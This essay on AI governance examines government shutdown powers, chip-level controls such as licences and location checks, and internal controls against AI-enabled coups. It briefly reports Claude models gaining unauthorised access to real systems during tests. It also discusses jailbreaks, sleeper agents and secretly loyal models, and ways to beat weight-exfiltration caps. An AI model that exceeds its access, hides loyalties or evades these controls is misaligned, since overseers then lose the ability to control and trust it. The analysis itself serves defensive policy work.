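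The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In its statement that night, it said applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

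The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the order. A tester's discovery of a jailbreak is evidence of weak safeguards, but it is not a covered incident, because nobody had died and the model had not concealed anything or pursued a goal of its own. The FRONTIER Act would have fitted better, provided officials could show an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Power | What must be true first | Does it reach unreleased models? | When it ends |
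|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Probably not | No expiry date |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A catastrophic risk is imminent | Yes, including use inside the company | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order |
| Export letter, as used on Fable 5 | No threshold set in advance for AI | Only where foreign nationals would have access | When Commerce lifts it |

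The suspension is good evidence that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, without a new statute or its own shutdown switch, if the company obeys. It is weaker evidence that a government can stop a company head acting alone. As Anthropic described it, the order concerned foreigners and would not have prevented an American executive from running either model inside the company during the suspension.

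### Who decides, what stops and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) object that plans for AI kill switches leave three things "dangerously unclear": who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Lieu covered all three when he defended his bill in August, two months before the article appeared.

Lieu argues that the Fable 5 episode forced Washington to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument", and that an emergency is the wrong time to invent procedure. His bill improves on this by naming the responsible official, but that official can act without anyone's consent and also hears the first appeal. A mistaken or vindictive Secretary could take a model away from millions of people, at least until a court intervened. Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, which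 was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models. He wanted it to include protection against political favouritism and to rest on third-party assessments, which the Kill Switch Act does not require before an order.

Lieu would use the graduated scale to decide what to shut off, and the Fable 5 case supports him on this point. Commerce restricted only foreigners, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had no way to carry out a partial order. An official can choose a mild measure only if engineers have already built it. A duty to maintain several ways of limiting a model would make government orders less drastic and easier to enforce.

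The sponsors' description of when a shutdown is justified does not match their bill. Lieu writes of a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the bill allows a shutdown only after an incident has occurred. Waiting gives officials firmer facts, but the harm may already have happened. Acting on a prediction is faster but invites disputes like the one between Sacks and Anthropic over a jailbreak. Lieu compares the proposed power to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars, but inspectors can examine a faulty brake and usually agree on what is wrong with it. They have much less experience judging which AI model failures are dangerous.

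Thierer's remaining objections, in Reason, are about whether the power would be useful. He points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems, and he thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about speed, because the Secretary must first hear of an incident and consult two other officials. The objection is weaker against the duty to maintain an off switch, which a company's own engineers could use within minutes. The sponsors' evidence of public support is also for this duty. In the poll they cite, 86% of voters backed requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down, but the poll does not show how many would trust the Secretary of Homeland Security to give the order.

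## The case for building limits into AI chips

A shutdown order works only if the people who run the machines obey it. A thief, a smuggler or a hostile state will not, and a company head who has decided to break the law may not either. Supporters of hardware limits therefore want to build some rules into AI chips, so that the rules apply to anyone who uses the chips.

Supporters of building limits into AI chips argue that a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, whose production depends on a few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, and only three firms produce that memory. By regulating these firms and the few that design the chips, governments could get a new feature into nearly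 every new AI chip. This would hardly affect other industries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Sastry and colleagues also point out that chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms or weights and send them around the world.

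A limit built into the chip matters most for actors whom punishment would not deter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of terrorists who don't care about punishment and states that are too powerful to punish. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a chip with a tamper-resistant module would let others verify compliance wherever the chip went. According to the paper, the main obstacle is getting countries to adopt such chips, although most of the mechanisms so far exist only as designs. James Petrie also wrote or co-wrote most of the detailed designs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

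### Location checks by signal delay

Export controls limit where companies may sell advanced chips, but a buyer can move a chip after the sale. A location check would let officials test whether the chip is still where the buyer said it would be. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature, and the landmark measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

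d = ct ÷ 2

where t is the delay and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Dividing by two allows for the journey in both directions. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a landmark server but can't make it arrive faster than light could travel the distance. A chip in Shanghai therefore can't appear to be next to a landmark server in Singapore, unless someone extracts its private key and puts the key in a device in Singapore. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has a secure area where the location check could run.

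Location checks might make export controls less sweeping. O'Gara and colleagues describe a government that fears smuggling through third countries and is considering restricting sales to those countries too. If the chips could prove where they were, honest buyers there could keep buying them. The owner does not have to reveal an exact address, because the chip can measure the delay itself and report only that it is in a permitted area.

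In a stricter version, the chip goes into a restricted mode when it can't confirm it is near an approved landmark. Whoever runs the landmarks could then disable a particular chip by not answering it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could send their queries anonymously, which would make it hard to single one out, and could accept landmarks run by several states.

### Caps on the links between chips

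During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Capping the speed of their links would leave each chip usable but make it hard to combine many of them into a supercomputer. The manufacturer or a regulator would assign a fixed set of chips to a group, or pod. Chips would exchange data at full speed within their pod and much more slowly with anything outside it. Engineers could enforce this limit by encrypting the links, so that a chip communicates at full speed only with chips that hold matching keys.

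Ansari describes a proposal to limit communication outside the pod to 1 gigabyte a second. It followed a request for ideas from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes modern network controllers that handle up to 100 gigabytes a second. At that speed, sending a model with one trillion weights of two bytes each over one link would take 20 seconds. Under the cap, it would take 33 minutes. Training requires many such exchanges, but a hospital running a small model within one pod would not notice the cap.

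Link caps suit export controls best, because a government could let a foreign buyer have chips for ordinary work without also supplying a supercomputer. The caps need no renewal after the sale, so officials get no continuing power over the buyer. Five of the eight AI treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also include limits on the speed or delay of links.

However, newer training methods need much less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Leading models are far larger, but a cap built into the hardware is hard to tighten once the chips are in use. Ansari also found no published calculation of a cap that would stop the largest training runs without harming legitimate scientific computing.

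### Licences that a chip verifies offline

A government can't reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip, because whoever holds it can disconnect it from the internet and put it in a shielded room. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission, so a regulator can turn it off without sending it anything.

The simplest design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. A licence is a small file that contains the chip's identification number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks by which a processor works. The regulator signs the file. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip then works through these steps:

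1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for a licence with its own identification number, a sensible allowance and a licence number higher than any it has used before.
2. It verifies the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it.
3. It permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
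4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

None of this needs an internet connection. The owner can email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and carry the licences into an isolated data centre on a storage device. But owners could hoard licences in case the regulator stopped granting them. To discourage this, the regulator could demand attestation that the chips have used up their old licences before it issues new ones.

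Petrie's 2025 design avoids most hoarding of licences. The chip generates a new random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a licence signed for that number. An old licence fails because the number has changed, and nobody can sign a licence for a number the chip has not yet generated.

Licences would help enforce export controls by making stolen and smuggled chips useless once their allowance ran out. Petrie thinks manufacturers might agree to build in the licences if doing so let them sell to customers they could not otherwise supply. The US government has already put conditions on such sales. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a legally contested deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. At home, a regulator could use the same licences as an emergency brake by refusing to renew them if a new model proved dangerous.

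### A licence example

Suppose the regulator licenses operations rather than clock cycles, and each licence lets one chip perform 10²¹ of them. If the chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the licence lasts

10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

A developer with 10,000 such chips needs 10,000 licences at a time. Each set of 10,000 is one grant of 10²⁵ operations, enough to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, needs ten grants and takes about 290 days. Key-holders can refuse any of the ten, so if tests during the fourth licence period reveal a dangerous ability, they can withhold the fifth grant and stop the run at 4 × 10²⁵ operations. But the developer would still have the partly trained model and could continue training it on chips that need no licence.

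The number of decisions depends on the number of chips. With 100,000 chips and the same licences, the developer would finish the run in 29 days on a single grant. To keep ten decisions, the regulator would have to cut each licence to 10²⁰ operations, which would last less than three days. The regulator therefore has to know how many chips each developer owns. Very short licences are also risky for honest users, because a broken connection to the regulator could halt their work. Petrie recommends that licences last at least long enough to restore contact by other means, perhaps days.

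A budget limits how much a chip computes, whatever the computation is for. The head of a company could use a current licence to run a model without safeguards, and would need only a small part of the budget to do it. The key-holders could refuse the next licence if they found out, but the harm might already be done.

### Three designs for metering

Licences and compute thresholds both depend on honest counting. Ansari observes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on figures that developers report, and have no independent technical way to check them. A meter in the chip could provide one, and Ansari compares three designs for it.

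| Design | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small blocks | Thousands of circuits each verify a licence and control a small part of the chip | An attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the chip | The blocks lie across the whole chip, with no single protective enclosure |
| One guarded processor | A separate processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip | Engineers can protect and inspect one small processor more easily | A single point of failure, which might also slow the chip down |
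| Existing counters | Firmware compares the chip's own usage counts with a licensed maximum | Cheapest, because the counters are already there | Designers made the counters for finding faults, and an owner may be able to alter them through the firmware |

Petrie's design uses many blocks, each of which generates its own nonce, verifies its own licence and keeps its own allowance. The allowance is zero each time the chip powers on, and each operation the block permits reduces it by one. One block might perform additions and another might route data, so without licences the chip would produce errors or nothing at all. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion. An attacker would have to overcome thousands of separate blocks on every chip, whereas in most computer security finding one weakness is enough.

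The H100's counters already record operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Ansari would first use these counters for domestic regulation in which cloud companies cooperate, and would develop guarded processors for international agreements, where cheating is a bigger worry. That seems sensible, because a domestic regulator can also inspect a company's premises and question its staff.

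But a meter that counts each chip's computation does not show how much went into a particular model. The meters would show the same totals whether a developer with 10,000 chips trained one large model or twenty small ones. To enforce a training threshold, a regulator has to know which chips were used to train which model.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A small guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, where it can monitor, encrypt and sign everything that passes. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and their memory. If the enclosure's sensors detect someone opening it, the system erases its secret keys. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it.

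To count the compute used to train a model, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. When another chip uses that result, its guarantee processor adds the new operations to the count and issues a new receipt. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁵ operations to one model. The final receipt records a total of 9 × 10²⁵, and the developer can prove to a regulator that the total is below 10²⁶ without revealing the exact figure or how it trained the model. The system has to avoid counting the same work twice when two later results use the same earlier result.

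These receipts would let a regulator verify a claim, but to stop anyone from breaking a rule, the guarantee processor would have to block forbidden work. It could halt any training run that exceeded a compute limit, or require safety tests at regular intervals and stop the run if the model failed one. It could also encrypt the finished weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, and only with certain safeguards in place. This would constrain the company head in a way that a compute budget does not, because if the head ordered staff to run the model without safeguards, the chips would not decrypt the weights.

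Petrie and Aarne suggest different levels of protection for these uses. If the system only verifies claims, an enclosure that shows when someone has opened it may be enough, because inspectors can investigate afterwards. If the chips have to enforce a rule in future, the enclosure must disable them before an attacker gets past it. For domestic law, they think ordinary data-centre software with attestation may be secure enough, because a large attack on it would be hard to hide. An international agreement would need stronger hardware. They estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development.

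The system is flexible because its rules can be updated. Guarantee processors might have to install an update every three months or block their chips from working. They would accept an update only if enough named parties had signed it, and different kinds of update could need different signatures. An update could change who must approve later updates, which would let new members join an agreement but would also let a group that briefly gained control shut everyone else out.

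An owner could also commit its own chips to a rule that even it could not remove for a fixed period, and the chips would provide proof of this to others. Two companies or two states could exchange such commitments without setting up an authority over both. Each would have to renew its commitment well before it expired, so that a failure to renew would give the other early warning.

FlexHEGs could support several kinds of law, including training thresholds, required safeguards and treaties, but only where engineers can express the rule as a property of the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. The chip performs the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Developers might also evade limits on a model's size by training several smaller models and combining them into one system.

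### Multi-party signing of training runs

A licence permits an amount of computing, and key-holders may know little about how the developer will use it. The multi-party signing that Sastry and colleagues describe is stricter, because every required party must sign the particular workload. A developer planning a large run would first describe it to the parties, including its size, purpose and safety measures. The developer would then send each party a fingerprint of the job to sign, and the chips would start only if every signature was valid and the job still matched its fingerprint.

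Sastry and colleagues call the proposal "speculative" and say that only extreme scenarios may justify it. It could spread power by preventing one developer from taking a risk on everyone's behalf, but it could also concentrate power, because anyone whose signature the chips required could block a technical advance. The paper cites cases in which well-meant veto rights stopped desirable projects, including some that would have served the veto's purpose.

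Their other worry is secrecy. The signatories can't judge a run without details, some of which may be trade secrets. One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. For example, a developer might prove that a run stays below a compute limit without disclosing the model's design. But nobody can yet turn "this model will be safe" into a statement that can be proved this way, so the signatories would still need to see some private information or trust an auditor who had seen it.

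Ansari also rates this idea as speculative and says nobody has built a prototype. Designers would have to work out who chooses the signatories, what happens when one doesn't answer, how much delay the approvals would cause, and how much of a job the signatures cover. Engineers often fix errors during a run, and if every fix needed new signatures, the developer would press for broad approvals that allowed many changes. Those would be easier to work with, but the signatories would know less about what they had approved.

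Multi-party signing fits a law or treaty that requires permission for training above a threshold. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would have an authority approve runs before they start. An authority can do this on paper, but with multi-party signing the chips would not start for a developer who ignored the authority.

### The signing key as the seat of authority

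A chip checks whether the signature on a licence matches a public key, but not whether the signer had the legal right to approve it. If a statute gives the decision to an independent commission but the chip manufacturer keeps the private key, the manufacturer decides in practice. A court might rule that a refusal was unlawful, but the chips would stay off until somebody with the key signed a licence. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences.

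Petrie's 2024 paper argues that manufacturers should not decide who gets a licence, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing customers. They could still deliver licences that a regulator had approved. But the manufacturer also holds the key used to sign the chip's firmware, and anyone who controlled that key could release firmware without the licence check. Dividing the regulator's key among five parties would therefore achieve little if one company could still replace the firmware alone.

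The design with many small blocks reduces this danger by wiring the regulator's public key into the circuits, where no firmware update can change it. But this also makes the key-holders hard to replace later. If a regulator became corrupt or a state left the agreement, the chips would still accept its signature. FlexHEGs allow the key-holders to be replaced, but whoever controls the updates then ultimately decides who holds the keys.

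Petrie suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. Suppose five parties each hold a key: the national regulator, an independent auditor and three foreign states. If the chips require any three signatures, no single party can approve or block a run. In general, if k of n signatures are required, it takes k parties to approve a run and n − k + 1 to block one. A national government that controlled its regulator and pressured the auditor into signing would have two signatures and still need one from abroad.

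This arrangement also lets the three foreign states approve a run that the national regulator opposes. The agreement could prevent this by requiring the regulator's signature and any two others. The government would then have a veto, but still could not approve a run without foreign consent. Engineers can implement any of these rules, so the hard part is agreeing on one. The auditor's key adds protection only if the developer can't choose the auditor or stop paying it after a refusal.

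Dividing the key also protects against theft, but the parties must avoid losing their keys. If three of the five keys disappeared, nobody could issue another licence, and every chip that depended on them would eventually stop working for good. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends storing the keys in specialised hardware and keeping encrypted backups in different places. It also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock them all.

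Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would let the people affected by an AI agent decide how much compute it gets. Supporters and objectors would spend a special voting currency. For each side, the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

Five supporters who contribute 4 units each have a combined strength of 100, while one objector who contributes 36 units, more than all five together, has a strength of 36. If the supporters win by a large enough margin, the agent receives a signed licence with an expiry date and a compute budget, up to a safety ceiling that the voters can't raise. Chandra and colleagues offer only a mathematical model, and they exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Their chips would still depend on the honesty of whoever counted the contributions and signed the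 licence.

### Shared control between states

The American government could on its own require licences for exported chips, but other countries would then depend on Washington to keep their data centres running. Ansari expects many states to reject this, and opponents of chip limits raise similar fears about back doors. A treaty could instead divide the power to grant licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body set quotas of operations and renew licences based on current risks, the user's legal status and compliance with safety rules. Refusing renewals everywhere would pause large-scale AI development, even on chips that buyers already own.

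Petrie and colleagues consider several ways for governments to share decisions about licensing chips. If a licence from any one government were enough, no state could cut off another's chips, but the most permissive government would decide for everyone, which is a form of the unilateralist's curse. Requiring every government to sign would prevent that but give each one a veto. A majority rule is a compromise, although states with many AI companies may not accept being outvoted.

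Petrie and colleagues also suggest limiting which uses of a chip any authority could take away. When a licence expired, the chip could still allow a permanent set of uses, such as work on small clusters or running certain approved models. They compare this to a bill of rights. The permanent rules would have to be right from the start, because whatever stops a government from removing them would also make loopholes hard to fix.

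States would also need reasons to trust the chips themselves. Petrie and colleagues imagine governments first requiring secure hardware in certain exported data centres and using it long enough to find its flaws. If the major powers later agreed on a treaty, their experts would examine the chip designs and take sample chips apart to check that they matched. The treaty body would also monitor chip factories.

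Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, while three include offline licensing and four include kill switches. If all chips were in monitored data centres, inspectors could have the power cut in an emergency even if the chips had no special features. Koopmanschap and Barten think hardware mechanisms would still be useful, because these would allow permitted work to continue and make monitoring cheaper.

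New chip features would not limit older chips in hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies. It could not trace the other 4.5 million to companies, but attributed about 1.1 million of them to China. Firmware updates might add licences to some existing chips, but officials would have to find the owners and make them install the updates.

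Petrie and colleagues used a simple game-theory model to study when states would keep such an agreement. They concluded that it could last under three conditions. Other states would have to catch a cheat early enough to keep its chance of winning an AI race to 75% or less. The states would also have to believe that an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and value victory at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. At all three limits, a state would do about as well by cheating as by keeping the agreement. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.

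Limits built into chips could make cheating on the treaty slower, since a state could not simply turn them off in the chips it already has. But a state that can manufacture advanced chips could make new ones without the limits, so the limits would delay its exit from the treaty without preventing it.

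## The case for splitting control inside AI companies and governments

A regulator that licenses chips can limit how much computing a company or ministry does, but the people in charge there still decide how to use it. Advocates of splitting control inside such organisations think the most dangerous single actor may be an executive, a senior engineer or a head of state. Unlike a thief, an executive already has permission to use the system and can often decide who else gets it.

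The fullest version of this argument is Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025. They focus on AI that outperforms the best human experts at work such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and judged that the systems of the time fell far short of that. Models have since become better at hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

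### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

Anyone who seizes power today needs help. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh, who argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to, because nobody wants to be on the losing side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on everyone else's silence to make the claim seem true. After taking power, the new rulers still need civil servants and workers. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the new rulers handed power back.

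AI workers loyal to one leader could end this dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers with robots and officials with software, and neither would refuse an order or go on strike. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Davidson thinks current American law might even allow an army to program its robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. A company's managers might likewise want AI engineers that carry out any legal instruction, because refusals would slow the work down.

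An executive with an obedient AI workforce could also tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might eventually control weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Davidson suggests that a plotter might need to corrupt only 10% of the AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

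Forethought's remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A company that kept its best model to itself could run millions of copies, all working on strategy or hacking for whoever was in charge. A mild form of exclusive access already exists. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that only its own staff would use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calculates that Model 2's lead on one index amounted to about a month of progress, though he suspects the index understates it. A month's lead is far too small for a coup, but Forethought expects much larger gaps once AI surpasses people at AI research.

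The argument assumes that AI can do nearly all the work of the people it replaces. An army that still needs human mechanics and drivers has people who can refuse orders. The danger would be greatest if one AI project were far ahead of the others, although Forethought considers it serious even when several companies are equally advanced.

### Technical and organisational limits

Forethought recommends a mixture of technical limits and organisational rules, which work only while people follow them.

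| Measure | Kind | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several approvals to use a model without safeguards | Technical, if software enforces it | Stops one person from opening the model alone | A new unsafe model that someone makes by further training |
| Separate teams for each stage of development | Organisational | Forces a plotter to find accomplices in several teams | Teams that all answer to the plotter |
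| Review of all code by several people | Organisational, unless the system rejects unreviewed code | Exposes hidden changes | Changes that the reviewers don't understand |
| Stored fingerprints of the weights | Technical, but only detects | Reveals later tampering | Anything already in the model |
| Several approvals for orders to autonomous weapons | Technical, if the weapons verify signatures | Stops one commander from acting alone | Approvers who all owe their jobs to the same leader |

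Fine-tuning, or further training, is hard to control because technical staff do it all the time in their research, and any run could produce a model that ignores its rules. Locking away the official helpful-only model therefore doesn't stop a researcher from making another. Forethought suggests that companies could avoid training helpful-only models, or let staff use them only through an interface that records every request. It admits that nobody yet has a robust defence against misuse of fine-tuning.

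Dividing the work mainly protects against secret loyalties. If one team prepares the training data, another trains the model and a third tests it, a plotter has to corrupt or deceive all three. But if the same AI system does the work of all three teams, whoever controls that system controls every stage. Forethought therefore wants different human teams in charge of different stages even after AI can do all the work.

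A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody trained into the model before the fingerprint was taken. To find such loyalties, Forethought wants independent auditors to search models for hidden goals. The auditors would need access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the history of the code that produced the model. But the methods for finding hidden goals are still new, and a company might refuse to give outsiders this much access. If a company did refuse, Forethought would let an internal team do the deeper audit and outsiders do a shallower one.

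Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough systems to stage a coup. Davidson's 10% figure suggests how hard this is. If three suppliers each provide a third of a robot army, and one supplier's robots are secretly loyal to a plotter, the plotter controls more than three times that share. The other robots would help only if they had orders to resist, and robots with standing orders to fight other robots would also be dangerous. Requiring several people to approve each order avoids this problem, but commanders may not have time to get approvals during an attack. A government might therefore require them only for operations inside its own borders.

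The remedy for exclusive access is instead to share capabilities with more people. Forethought proposes sharing strategic capabilities widely, giving hacking capabilities first to defenders of critical systems, and putting several government bodies in charge of military capabilities. Some opponents of built-in limits go further and see openly released models as a check on power.

### Two-party authorization and caps on outgoing data

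The measures companies have publicly described mostly protect model weights from theft. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* argued in July 2023 that two-party control was necessary for advanced AI, and that governments might eventually require such measures through procurement or regulation. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the system the company had built by the release of Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These controls make it less likely that a thief could get the weights with one stolen account.

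Anthropic considered its other main protection more experimental. It caps how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. The time needed to copy a model is

t = S ÷ r

where S is its size in bits and r is the cap in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 10 megabits a second a thief would need

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

The rate is an illustration, because Anthropic has not published its own. During those nine days, security staff could notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so a complete copy would take weeks at this rate. Thieves could save time by compressing the weights. They could also use several exits at once, so the cap has to apply to total traffic across all of them. In 2025 Anthropic called its caps preliminary and hoped eventually to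 make them tight enough that a thief would struggle to finish before someone noticed.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale in 2024 that ranks security by the strongest attacker it can withstand. Level 1 protects against amateurs and level 2 against professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 protects against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 protects against the standard operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 against their top-priority operations. Matching Anthropic's measures to these attackers gives roughly the following:

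| Measure | Attackers it aims to stop | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Staff devices run only approved software | Users of ordinary malware | 2 |
| Second approval for access to weights | A criminal with one stolen account; an insider without access | 3 |
| Cap on outgoing data | A criminal group already inside the network | 3, perhaps higher with a tight cap |
| Networks with no outside connection | State hackers | 4 or 5 |

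*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about level 3, which seems generous to Anthropic on insider threats. Anthropic doesn't claim that its standard protects against "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore excludes the people best placed to misuse their access, including the employees who use the two-party system.

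According to Anthropic's policy history, the exclusion was narrower until 14 May 2025, the month the standard took effect. Before then, it explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". When Anthropic announced the new protections, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, but the standard still excluded them in February 2026.

People outside the company may also be able to access the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, points out that Anthropic's security standard promises protection from corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies' cloud services also run Anthropic's models.

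### Plans for stricter control of insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stricter controls once AI can compress two years of progress into one. Developers would then need to stop even their most privileged employees from getting around the rules on internal use, "up to and including the company's CEO". But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

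Anthropic's plan relies more on surveillance. By January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people and by other AI systems. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything" in its safety roadmap, updated in October 2026. Such records could expose an executive who opened a model without safeguards, though perhaps only afterwards. They also help only if somebody looks in the right place. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic failed to notice 141,006 occasions on which a test gave its models unintended internet access. It found them only in a large review that followed the incident at OpenAI.

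A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a stored model, but not that the stored model is the one answering questions. One of Anthropic's prototypes checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would make it harder to swap in a secretly altered model. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the text that its models send through its internal systems, and this has already exposed one harmless fault.

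Isolated networks, which have no outside connection, are further off. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to improve its security broadly by July 2027, but it thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the danger might arrive before those improvements are in place.

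OpenAI's November 2026 account of its new controls describes barriers around models and leaves oversight of executives to an advisory group and a board committee. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework also uses RAND's security levels to set its targets. Neither approach by itself establishes who could refuse an order from the head of the company.

Protecting the weights also does little about people who use a model without copying it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026, without needing to break the two-party lock. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, for eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats. *Anthropic's August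 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out that Anthropic did not notice this at the time. If contractors could use a model without those filters by accident, an executive could presumably arrange it on purpose.

### Legal duties, whistleblowers and contracts

California's SB 53 gives these controls some legal backing. A large developer's safety framework must cover how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, whether by outsiders or by its own people. The law lets the company choose the measures and does not define who counts as authorised, so the head of the company could authorise a transfer.

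The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its security chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, and these must include insiders. An exclusion as broad as Anthropic's seems to conflict with this requirement, though a company could argue that protecting against less privileged insiders is enough.

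A promise in a company's safety policy may not be a legal duty. Anthropic, for example, handles SB 53's requirements in compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy. Moving a commitment about the chief executive from that policy into the framework that SB 53 requires would make it enforceable.

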